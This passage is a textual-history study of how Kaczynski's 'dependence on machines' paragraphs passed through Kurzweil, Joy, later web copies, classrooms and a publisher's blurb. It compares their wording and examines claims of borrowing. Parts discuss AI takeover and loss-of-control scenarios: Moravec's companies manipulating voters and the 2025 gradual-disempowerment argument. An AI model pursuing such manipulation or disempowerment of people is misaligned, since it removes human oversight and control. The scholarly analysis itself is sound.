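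Joy could have found a much closer match in Moravec's other writing. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec predicts that robots will make more of their own decisions as they become more competent, and that "At the same time they will become indispensable." He explains that human minds evolved for Stone Age life and can't hold the complexity of the modern world, so more and more essential work goes on outside them. This is very close to paragraph 173, and Moravec wrote it in July 1991, four years before the manifesto appeared. Moravec also expects the robots to develop purposes of their own, which Kaczynski's argument doesn't require. Nothing suggests that Kaczynski had read *The Universal Robot*, and two people thinking about the same subject could easily arrive at the same idea.

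Moravec and Kaczynski disagree about elite control. In the 1993 version, Moravec considers a future in which a small class of hereditary owners lives off the robots while everyone else scrapes by selling services to the owners. He dismisses this possibility in a sentence or two, arguing that the majority would vote to change the system. Moravec may be too confident about voters, but he at least considers how ordinary people could resist, which Kaczynski hardly does.

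The remedy Moravec likes would give people much the same life as one of the outcomes Kaczynski dreads. Moravec's government would tax the robots and keep everybody healthy and amused, very much as the "soft-hearted liberals" do in Kaczynski's passage. The Futurist (1999) reported that Moravec suggests in *Robot* that humans might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve, and Kaczynski's passage ends with a similar comparison to "domestic animals".

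Kaczynski and Moravec defended opposite judgments with the same evidence. Both thought that evolution had fitted people for small groups of hunter-gatherers, and both blamed crowding for some of the misery of modern life. Kaczynski concluded that idleness would demoralize people, while Moravec concluded that our ancestors had prepared us well for "lives as idle rich" and hoped that robots would let people return to something like tribes. Moravec's example of the Gulf states is a slightly better test of the effects of idleness than Kaczynski's example of aristocrats, because it covers whole populations, but citizens of those states still had jobs, families to raise and political concerns.

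Joy's claim is strongest when Kaczynski's argument is applied to Moravec's safeguards. Moravec's plan works only while voters can supervise companies far more intelligent than they are. In the 1993 version he mentions, almost in passing, that he expects those companies to study human psychology in order to sell things, and eventually to manage people with small nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers." But the same people are supposed to write the companies' laws and set their taxes, and they would live entirely on the proceeds. If the companies began to bend the laws, voters might not notice, and if they did, they could hardly afford to shut the companies down.

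## Comparing the wording of the copies

Joy names his source in his first endnote, which makes the passage a good test of whether shared mistakes reveal who copied from whom. Kurzweil named Kaczynski but not the copy of the manifesto he quoted from, so shared mistakes might help identify that copy.

### How copying errors reveal a source

A variant is a place where two copies differ in wording. A shared variant is a departure from the original that appears in both copies, like the "will" in the dam example. It suggests that one copyist used the other's copy, or that both used an earlier copy that already had the mistake. Identifying a shared variant requires knowing the original wording, because two accurate copies will agree even if they were made from different sources.

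Two people can also make the same mistake independently, especially when it is an easy one to make. Kurzweil's mistake about the *Times* also appears in the heading of an electronic copy of The Washington Post's *The Unabomber Manifesto* (1995), prepared for Apple's Newton handheld computer. He might have taken it from a copy like that one, but so many people have made it that sharing it is almost no evidence of who read whom.

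A much smaller mistake can be better evidence of a common source. One transcription of the *Post*'s supplement, under the name FC, begins with the newspaper's introductory note, which has a stray space before the closing quotation mark in the phrase "with intent to kill". Another web copy of FC (1995) includes the note with the same stray space. Nobody would add that space on purpose, so the two copies very likely share a source.

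Copyists also correct mistakes, which removes evidence of where a copy came from. The person who prepared a 2019 copy of FC, for example, started from another web version and fixed "a number of typos". The variants that last longest are therefore those that still make sense, because nobody notices them.

### Six phrases in five copies

Apart from punctuation and obvious typing errors, these five copies of the passage differ in only six places:

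| *Post*, transcribed | *Post*, online | Web copy, 1995 | Kurzweil, 1999 | Joy, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all power | all power | all the power | all the power | all the power |
| as machines become | as machines become | machines become | machines become | machines become |
| more and more of their decisions | more and more of their decisions | more of their decision | more of their decisions | more of their decisions |
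| turn the machine off | turn the machines off | turn the machines off | turn the machines off | turn the machines off |
| or to make them | or to make them | or to make them | or to make them | or make them |
| most certainly will not be free | most certainly will not be free | most certainly will not be free | most certainly will not be free | will most certainly not be free |

The *Post*'s online text of FC includes corrections that the newspaper ran on 22 September 1995. The web copy is *Unabomber's Manifesto* (1995), which was on Pathfinder, Time Warner's website, by 20 September, the day after the *Post* printed its supplement.

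Both *Post* texts have "the present once" for "the present one" in paragraph 170 and "would spent" in paragraph 176, errors that probably come from the supplement itself. Their agreement on "all power" may therefore reflect only one newspaper's typesetting. But Kaczynski also approved the edition in *The Road to Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2008), where he says that the text differs from his manuscript only in trivial ways, such as spelling and punctuation. It has "all power", "as machines become" and "more and more of their decisions". Those are almost certainly the words he wrote, and the web copy, Kurzweil and Joy all depart from them.

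Kurzweil and Joy both have the correct word, "machines", in the phrase about turning machines off, but each could have got it right without copying from the other. Kaczynski's sentence continues "because they will be so dependent on them", which calls for a plural, and both his own edition and the *Post*'s online text have "machines". The singular "machine" in the transcription is either the transcriber's mistake or a misprint that the *Post* later corrected.

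That leaves Kurzweil and Joy with three shared variants, all in paragraph 173. As a very rough estimate, if two copyists working independently each made three slips in 600 words, and a slip was equally likely anywhere, the chance that they slipped in the same three places would be about one in 36 million, because there are 600 × 599 × 598 ÷ 6 ways to choose three places out of 600. But slips are more likely in some places than others. A typist can easily skip the repetition in "more and more", or drop a second "as" that the sentence doesn't need. If slips were likely in only 30 places in the passage, the chance would rise to about one in 4,000, which is still small enough to ignore.

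Errors in the copies that researchers work from are a more realistic worry. The transcription of the *Post* has many, and a scanned text of Kurzweil's book can lose the full stop after "might occur". A scanner might conceivably drop an "as" too, but it would have to be the same "as" that is missing from the 1995 web copy and Joy's essay.

### Where Kurzweil got his text

The web copy had all three shared variants more than three years before Kurzweil's book came out, so Kurzweil didn't introduce them. His text must come from the Pathfinder copy, a later copy of it, or an earlier file from which both texts derive.

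The Pathfinder copy spread quickly. Elliott Parker, writing from a Central Michigan University address, e-mailed it on 20 September and credited Dwight Silverman of the *Houston Chronicle* with the tip. By April 1996 it was on a CD-ROM of telecommunications files. Someone apparently typed the copy in a great hurry, since the three paragraphs of the passage contain eight obvious typos, including "better that human beings", "his car of his personal computer" and "the may simply decide". Kurzweil's version has none of them.

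Ordinary correction would produce this pattern, so it is not good evidence against a connection. A careful reader would fix "the may simply decide" but leave "all the power", which is grammatical. One phrase looks partly corrected. Kaczynski wrote "more and more of their decisions", the web copy has "more of their decision", and Kurzweil has "more of their decisions". Somebody seems to have restored the "s", which the grammar required, but not the optional "and more".

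The corrector could have been Kurzweil, his publisher or whoever made a copy in between. In note 22 to his eighth chapter, Kurzweil says that the full text is on "numerous web pages" and gives the address of one, a plain text file on a Northern Illinois University server. That file is the obvious candidate for his source, but he offers it as a place to read the manifesto and doesn't say that he quoted from it. He also gives the title *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which the Pathfinder copy omits, so he had probably seen another source, perhaps just a newspaper article.

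It matters which family of copies Kurzweil used, because the Pathfinder typist did more damage to the text elsewhere. In paragraph 182, Kaczynski writes that the French and Russian revolutionaries succeeded in "destroying the old society". Two sentences later, he says that he wants only "to destroy the existing form of society". The typist evidently skipped from the first "destroy" to the second. In the Pathfinder copy, the revolutionaries succeed in "destroying the existing form of society", and Kaczynski's statement of his own aim is missing.

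That statement answers Kurzweil's complaint that the Luddites had no workable alternative. If his copy had the same gap, he never read the statement, but whoever corrected the typing errors may also have filled the gap. The typist made a similar jump in paragraph 170, skipping from one "new problems" to another and leaving out the claim that technical progress brings problems nobody can predict.

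In the foreword to his 2008 book, where he also cites Joy's essay, Kaczynski complains that every earlier version of the manifesto he knows of in English or French has numerous errors. He says some omit whole sentences and some change or obscure the meaning of an entire paragraph. Paragraph 182 of the Pathfinder copy supports his complaint.

His own edition may have started from one of these faulty copies. An electronic copy of the edition, made in 2009, has at least seven of the Pathfinder typist's errors between paragraphs 170 and 184, including "his car of his personal computer", "prestige an power" and "Once can envision". Most likely someone, either while preparing the book or while putting it online, corrected one of the faulty web files against a better text and missed a few errors. In either case, the edition is still good evidence for "all power", because a corrector who started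 from "all the power" must have had a reason to remove "the".

### Testing the method on Joy

Joy copied the passage from Kurzweil, but the wording alone can't prove it. The three variants that his essay shares with Kurzweil's book show that his text doesn't come straight from the *Post*. He could also have found those three phrases on the web, and Kurzweil's version has no wording of its own that Joy could have repeated. Without Joy's endnote and his mention of Kurzweil, a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether he had used the book or a tidied web copy.

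The heading shows that Joy copied the passage from Kurzweil. Joy printed "THE NEW LUDDITE CHALLENGE" above it, a heading that Kurzweil had written for his own book and that Joy would hardly have invented independently. Joy's extract also begins and ends where Kurzweil's does, but this is weaker evidence, since paragraphs 172 to 174 form a natural unit and two readers might both have chosen them. Comparing the copies therefore gives the right answer without Joy's help, but only if the researcher compares everything Joy copied, including the heading, which Kaczynski didn't write.

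Only Joy's version has the variants "or make them" and "will most certainly not be free". It is simpler to suppose that they arose when Joy or someone at *Wired* prepared the essay than that they came from the partial preprint in which Joy first read Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil's published text agrees with Kaczynski in both places, so if the preprint had the variants, somebody must have introduced both mistakes and then corrected them before publication, while leaving the three older variants alone. A proofreader who checked the preprint against a web copy could have corrected only those two, because the web copy had the older variants too.

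The two changes, moving "will" and dropping a repeated "to", look like the kind people make when they retype a sentence. A typist holds a few words in mind at a time and types them as he would naturally say them. An editor with firm views on style might have made the same changes deliberately, although editors usually leave quotations alone. The wording doesn't show whether Joy or his editors made the changes.

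The two changes, whoever made them, help show where a later copy came from. A copy taken from Joy would probably repeat both, while one taken from Kurzweil or the web would have neither, except by accident.

### Whether the changes affect the argument

Joy's version differs from what Kaczynski wrote by about six words in 600. One word is extra, four are missing and one is in a different place. That is quite accurate for a text that had passed through a hurried typist, at least one corrector, a book and a magazine.

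Most of the changes make no difference to the meaning. Handing over "all the power" is the same as handing over "all power", and the change of wording in "will most certainly not be free" doesn't affect the claim. The loss of "and more" matters slightly. In Kaczynski's sentence, people let machines make "more and more" of their decisions, which describes a continuing process. "More of their decisions" could describe a single step. The argument about dependence works only if the process continues, because no single step leaves people unable to switch the machines off. But the sentence before it says that people might "drift" into dependence, and the sentence after it begins with "Eventually", so a reader of Kurzweil or Joy would still understand that Kaczynski meant something gradual.

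Kurzweil's book has another, more damaging error in paragraph 121, which he quotes in his dialogue with Molly. Kaczynski wrote that medical science depends on "progress" in chemistry, physics and other fields, but Kurzweil has "programs". Kaczynski meant that the sciences advance together, and "programs" makes him sound as if he were talking about university departments or software. Kurzweil says in the same chapter that he is dictating the rest of the book to his company's speech-recognition program. Such programs often confuse words that sound alike, which may explain the mistake, but he may equally have copied it from someone else. Joy didn't quote paragraph 121, so the error isn't in his essay.

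### What the copyists removed around the passage

The copyists changed the text around Kaczynski's words much more than the words themselves. The *Post* version in 1995 opened with a note linking the writer to three murders and 16 bombings and explaining that he had threatened to send another bomb. The Pathfinder copy replaced the note with one line saying that the full text of the Unabomber's manifesto follows. Kurzweil and Joy told their readers nothing about the writer until after the passage.

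Kurzweil also removed the paragraph numbers, and Joy did not put them back. Kaczynski used the numbers to refer readers to earlier steps in his argument. Paragraph 170, for example, refers to paragraph 103, and paragraph 175 to the end of 163. The three paragraphs Kurzweil chose contain no such references, so deleting the numbers left no broken references. But a "172" at the start would have shown readers that 171 paragraphs came before it and helped anyone who wanted to look them up. Without the number, the passage reads like a complete short essay.

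The name "FC" also disappeared, and with it the explanation of "we", which Kaczynski gives in paragraph 180 as "we (FC)". He uses "we" four times in the passage, and a reader who has not yet reached his name has to guess who "we" are. "We only point out" sounds like a cautious academic, and in Joy's essay the passage comes just after a description of Kurzweil's book, so the natural guess is Kurzweil.

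Kurzweil's heading makes that guess more likely, and it can also mislead someone who already knows that Kaczynski wrote the passage. The manifesto's headings are in capitals, and these paragraphs come under "THE FUTURE", a set of predictions about what will happen if industrial society survives. Joy's extract has "THE NEW LUDDITE CHALLENGE" in the same place, also in capitals, as if Kaczynski had called himself a Luddite and were issuing the challenge.

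## Who copied the passage after 2000

In July 2001, when Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* was in cinemas, the technology news site Slashdot published *A.I. and the Future*, a short article on whether machines would come to dominate people. It has no byline, but commenters attribute it to Jon Katz, who also reviewed books for the site. The article quotes the last four sentences of paragraph 173, which end with people unable to switch the machines off.

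He credits the sentences to Kaczynski's "infamous manifesto". He names Kurzweil only as a forecaster who expects people to merge with their machines, without mentioning that Kurzweil had printed the same sentences, and he doesn't name Joy.

Katz's extract contains "machines become" and "more of their decisions", two of the three variants that Kurzweil and Joy share. The third, "all the power", comes earlier in the paragraph, before his extract begins. So he didn't copy directly from the *Post*, but he could have used Kurzweil, Joy or a tidied web copy. The two changes found only in Joy's version would have shown whether he used Joy, but both are in paragraph 174, which Katz didn't quote. He also introduced his own error by dropping "just" from "just turn the machines off".

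Katz knew Kurzweil's book, which he had reviewed for Slashdot in January 1999. In the review, he urged readers to take Kurzweil seriously and mentioned Kurzweil's forecast of a neo-Luddite movement, but not Kaczynski. In the 2001 article, he wrote that the excerpt made him think, "not for the first time", that it was a shame its author had turned to murder. So he had probably seen the passage before, but it could have been in the book, Joy's essay or the manifesto. He correctly credited Kaczynski, but that doesn't show he had looked at the manifesto itself.

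Katz's summary changes the argument more than his quotation does. Katz writes in his first sentence that Kaczynski "predicts" that humanity "will easily drift" into dependence on machines, but Kaczynski wrote that it "might easily permit itself to drift". Katz also leaves out the supposition in paragraph 172 and the argument about elite control in paragraph 174, so his readers get a single forecast.

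The cuts seem to have affected the discussion too. Some readers replied that machines have no free will, or that engineers could build in Asimov's Three Laws. Kaczynski had said that he wasn't suggesting the machines would seize power, but Katz hadn't quoted that sentence. One reader still saw that people could lose control without machines seizing it, and gave air traffic control as an example. The reader wrote that planes already more or less navigated by themselves, and that once they could also avoid each other and land, the pilot would be an emergency backup who probably couldn't do anything.

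Another reader disputed the argument's last premise, that switching off the machines would amount to suicide. The reader argued that people cook on grills and live in tents after a hurricane, so if the machines died, they would go back to doing things the hard way. But Kaczynski was describing a whole society that had lost its machines, whereas a hurricane hits one region while the rest of the country still has electricity and can send food.

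### The passage in the classroom

Every reprint of Joy's essay also reproduces the passage, and university teachers have made several. Course websites at MIT and the University of Texas have hosted the essay. Grinnell College's *Evolution of Technology (TEC 154 2014S)* (2014) lists it as a chapter in a textbook anthology, so students there read Kaczynski's words as Joy had copied them from Kurzweil. A critical reply from John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid follows the essay.

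Students who have only Joy's essay can easily miss that Kaczynski wrote the passage. Two of the ten questions in Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"* ask students to compare Joy with Kurzweil, but none mentions Kaczynski. A student who took the passage for Kurzweil's would think Kurzweil was as gloomy as Joy, and would struggle to say what the two men disagreed about.

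At least one teacher seems to have made this mistake. *Week 3*, an undated set of class slides, has a slide headed "The New Luddite Challenge". A later slide says that Joy quotes "Kurzweil's prediction of the future" if nobody controls computers, and then "goes on to talk about" Kaczynski. The long quotation at that point in the essay is Kaczynski's. The slides then quote the opening of the manifesto, about the Industrial Revolution, so their writer knew of it but apparently didn't connect it with the passage in Joy's essay.

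An undated bibliography on Stanford University's computer science site, apparently for a student project, lists all four texts: the manifesto, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, *Robot* and Joy's essay. Its latest dated entries are from March and April 2000, so somebody may have compiled it within months of the essay. A reader could have used it to trace both of Joy's long quotations to their sources. The bibliography miscopies the subtitle of Moravec's *Robot* as "Mere Machine or Transcendent Mind" instead of "Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind". *The End of the World*, a computer scientist's reading list at the University of Michigan, includes both Joy's essay and Kurzweil's 1999 book.

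The fullest record of how a course used these texts is the *Course Reader* for a class on ethics and technology that the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway taught at the University of California, Davis. It lists the manifesto near the beginning, under "Technology", and Joy's essay much later, under "More Ways to Die", followed by Kurzweil's reply, *Promise and Peril*.

Rogaway may not have assigned the manifesto, Kurzweil and Joy in the same term. In the schedule for *Ethics in an Age of Technology* (Rogaway 2017), he assigned Joy and Kurzweil for 23 October, in a week called "End of mankind", but not the manifesto. In the 2019 schedule of the same name (Rogaway 2019), he assigned paragraphs 1 to 135 of the manifesto for 10 April and the rest for 12 April, and had students write a two-sentence summary of every section. That schedule didn't include Joy or Kurzweil.

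The 2019 students had to say what "The Future" argues as a whole, including its call to dump the system, which Joy's essay leaves out. The 2017 students read the passage only in Joy's essay, though they could have found the original in the course reader. The course reader doesn't include *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, through which the passage reached Joy, so a student comparing his essay with the manifesto would find a heading in the essay that isn't in the manifesto, and would have to look elsewhere to learn that Kurzweil wrote it.

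### Joy's words in Kaczynski's book

In 2010, the small American publisher Feral House published *Technological Slavery* (Kaczynski 2010), a collection of Kaczynski's writings that includes the full manifesto. A page at the front, headed "From the Publisher", quotes Joy's essay to recommend the book.

| Joy in *Wired* | The publisher's page |
|---|---|
| He is no apologist for Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured his friend Gelernter | Missing |
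| He could easily have been the next target | Kept, as the opening sentence |
| Kaczynski's actions were murderous and criminally insane | Missing, with no ellipsis |
| Kaczynski is a Luddite, but saying so doesn't dismiss his argument | Kept, with an ellipsis after it, although nothing is missing there |
| He saw some merit in "this single passage" | He saw some merit in "[Kaczynski's writing]" |
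| He felt compelled to confront it | Missing, with no ellipsis |
| Two paragraphs on unintended consequences | Missing, with no ellipsis |
| He showed friends the quotation from Kurzweil's book | Kept, with Kurzweil's name added before the title |

The quotation has three unmarked cuts. The ellipsis replaces a semicolon, but it misleads readers into assuming that the editor has marked the cuts. The worst cut is the sentence in which Joy condemns the bombings, because the sentences on either side now read as if he had written them consecutively.

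The brackets are more honest, because they show that an editor changed the words. But readers expect a bracketed phrase to clarify the original, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and this one broadens its meaning. Joy had found some merit in a passage of about 600 words. The publisher makes him appear to find it in Kaczynski's writing generally, and puts the altered quotation at the front of a book of more than 400 pages, much of which Kaczynski wrote after Joy's essay came out.

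The same page begins with Kaczynski's convictions, including those for killing three people, and says that Feral House isn't trying to justify his crimes. But it leaves out Joy's opinion of those crimes. A reader could reasonably conclude that a man who had feared for his life came to admire the bomber's work, a reading Joy had gone out of his way to prevent.

The page introduces the quotation with the claim that "technophiles" like Kurzweil and Joy had "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, but it doesn't quote Kurzweil. His book would have supported the claim much better than this quotation does, and the publisher could have quoted it unaltered. In the book, Kurzweil called the manifesto well written and said he was surprised by how much of it he agreed with.

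Kaczynski was probably not responsible for the editing. In a note dated December 2009, he says that he has no control over how the publisher promotes the book and expects to find some of the promotion offensive. He also dislikes the new title. The book is a revised version of the 2008 collection *The Road to Revolution*, which he says was "riddled with errors", most of them not his fault. His foreword repeats his complaint about copies of the manifesto that drop sentences and change the meaning. The publisher's quotation from Joy, a few pages before the foreword, also drops sentences and changes the meaning.

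Kaczynski himself uses Joy more carefully. In the foreword he argues that technological progress will certainly end in disaster, either physical or to human dignity, and says this "is not an eccentric opinion". To show that others are frightened too, he names the astronomer Martin Rees, the judge Richard Posner and Joy, and cites the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He says all three worry mainly about physical disaster and machines supplanting people, which fairly describes Joy's essay. He adds that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason.

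Kaczynski cites Joy in support of his view but doesn't mention that Joy's essay quotes him. His passage was part of what had frightened Joy, so the two men didn't reach the same fear entirely independently. Joy's worries about self-replication and engineered diseases came from other sources, though.

### Kaczynski's reply to Kurzweil

Kaczynski eventually answered Kurzweil at length in *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). The essay attacks people who expect technology to make them immortal. Its main targets are Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. The text in circulation is revised, since its notes cite newspapers from 2017 and mention January 2018.

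Kaczynski never says that Kurzweil had quoted him, and he doesn't mention Joy. One reason may be that he was answering a different book. His page references to Kurzweil go as high as 599, which fits *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) but not the much shorter *Age of Spiritual Machines*. He almost certainly knew about the quotation, though, because he had cited Joy's essay years earlier, and Joy says there exactly where he found the passage. Kaczynski is also silent about Kelly, who had called a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010) "The Unabomber Was Right". He was accusing these people of living in a fantasy world, so perhaps he saw no reason to thank them.

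In the essay, Kaczynski responds to Kurzweil's 1999 proposal that people merge with their machines. His argument begins with what he calls self-propagating systems, such as governments and corporations, which compete to survive and grow. He argues that systems that spend resources on kindness compete less well than those that don't, so in the long run systems look after people only when it benefits the systems.

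He considers the objection that governments and companies already care for people who are no use to them, including the very old and prisoners serving life sentences. He replies that these systems still need most people's work, and that the useful majority would resent cruelty to the others, partly because they expect to grow old themselves. He argues that no such majority would remain once machines had made everyone useless.

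He thinks merging with machines would only delay this. The system would keep the human part of a hybrid only while it was worth its cost, and would replace it once a cheaper artificial part was available. Any human parts that survived would have to lose love, compassion and the desire for freedom, because these interfere with useful work. He says the same would happen to human minds copied into computers. He notes that Kurzweil seems to agree that hybrids would eventually become wholly artificial.

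The 2016 argument differs from the passage in ways that make it stronger. The machines no longer have to be better than people at everything, including art and conversation, but only at the technical decisions that help the systems survive. The elite no longer decides everyone else's fate, because the systems discard its members too once they use more resources than they contribute. The argument also omits the soft-hearted liberals who kept humanity as contented pets, presumably because a system that spent resources on the pets would lose to one that didn't.

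The weak point is how much Kaczynski expects competition to decide. People still run governments and companies, and they have sometimes agreed to limit competition, as when they banned child labor. His conclusion follows only if no society can control its own development, which he claims to have shown in an earlier chapter. His biological evidence is also weak. Nearly all species that ever existed are extinct, but that is little help in predicting how long any particular one will last. He also claims that extinctions speed up when surroundings change quickly, but admits in a note that he has no explicit authority for this and mainly considers it "just common sense".

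This reply is closer to Moravec's argument about competing robot industries than to the 1995 passage. Kaczynski could have found that argument in Joy's essay, which he cites and which quotes it soon after discussing Kaczynski, but he didn't necessarily take it from there. He doesn't cite Moravec in the reply, his wording is different, and he had been writing about competition between organizations since the manifesto.

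### Resemblance and borrowing

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas et al. (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future through many small steps, without any sudden takeover by AI. Much of their argument will be familiar to readers of Joy's essay.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to give them what they want. Resisting this will put people at a disadvantage, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to competitors that don't. The paper also expects AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for humans to supervise it properly.

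Several of these steps match premises of the dependence argument. Like Kaczynski, Kulveit and colleagues say that none of this requires the machines to plot against anyone. They also distinguish between humans handing power over to AI and a small group of humans holding it, roughly as Kaczynski does in paragraphs 173 and 174.

The paper also describes a scenario similar to the one in Joy's quotation from Moravec, in which robot industries price people out. In the paper's version, called "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

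The paper contains passages that closely resemble both of the long quotations near the start of Joy's essay, yet its reference list includes nothing by Joy, Kaczynski, Kurzweil or Moravec. It does credit other writers, and devotes a section to earlier work. It cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the danger that necessities will become unaffordable, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on work too complex to oversee. It also quotes a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that describes "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems", and presents this as a match for its own scenario.

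A missing citation doesn't prove that nothing was borrowed. Some scholars might be reluctant to cite a murderer, even for an idea they had taken from him, but they would have had no such reason to avoid citing Moravec or Joy, whose essay is famous and respectable. The paper's wording also gives no sign of copying. It uses the word "drift", but for institutions drifting away from what people want, while Kaczynski's sentence describes people drifting into dependence.

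The resemblance is weak evidence that the paper's argument came from the passage, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a historian starts with a 20 percent chance that it did. If it did, the chance of a paper much like this one was, say, 95 percent. If it didn't, the chance was still, say, 80 percent, because its authors had also read Christiano, Critch and Russell. The resemblance then raises the historian's estimate from 20 percent to only about 23 percent. Suppose instead that the paper contained an odd slip from Kurzweil's copy, one that a borrower would repeat half the time and anyone else would make one time in a thousand. The estimate would then rise to more than 99 percent.

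The idea could still have reached the paper indirectly. Many people who work on AI have read Joy, and one of them might have passed on the argument in conversation or in an article that didn't mention him. But neither the citations nor the wording shows that this happened.

The two arguments also differ on why people couldn't take back control. In Kaczynski's passage, people need the machines too much to switch them off. In the paper, the main problem is that institutions no longer need people, who therefore have nothing to bargain with. Both could be true, but keeping older methods working would help with the first problem and do little for the second.

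On this point the paper is closer to Kaczynski's reply to Kurzweil than to the passage. Kaczynski wrote in 2016 that systems look after people because they still need them, and the paper says much the same about states and companies. But even this idea could have come from other sources. The paper cites a 1987 book on Arab rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and depend much less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists have long argued that such governments have less reason to listen to the public.

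*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this sort and calls them a "new class" that emerged recently. They are fairly new as a subject of academic research on existential risk, but the idea is much older. A version appeared in Joy's *Wired* article in 2000, and Moravec had published one in 1991. The first story on Rogaway's reading list, E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, dates from 1909. In it, people live underground and rely on a single machine for everything they need, and by the time it breaks down, nobody understands the whole machine. Kaczynski's argument about dependence resembles Forster's story, but resemblance alone doesn't prove that he borrowed it.
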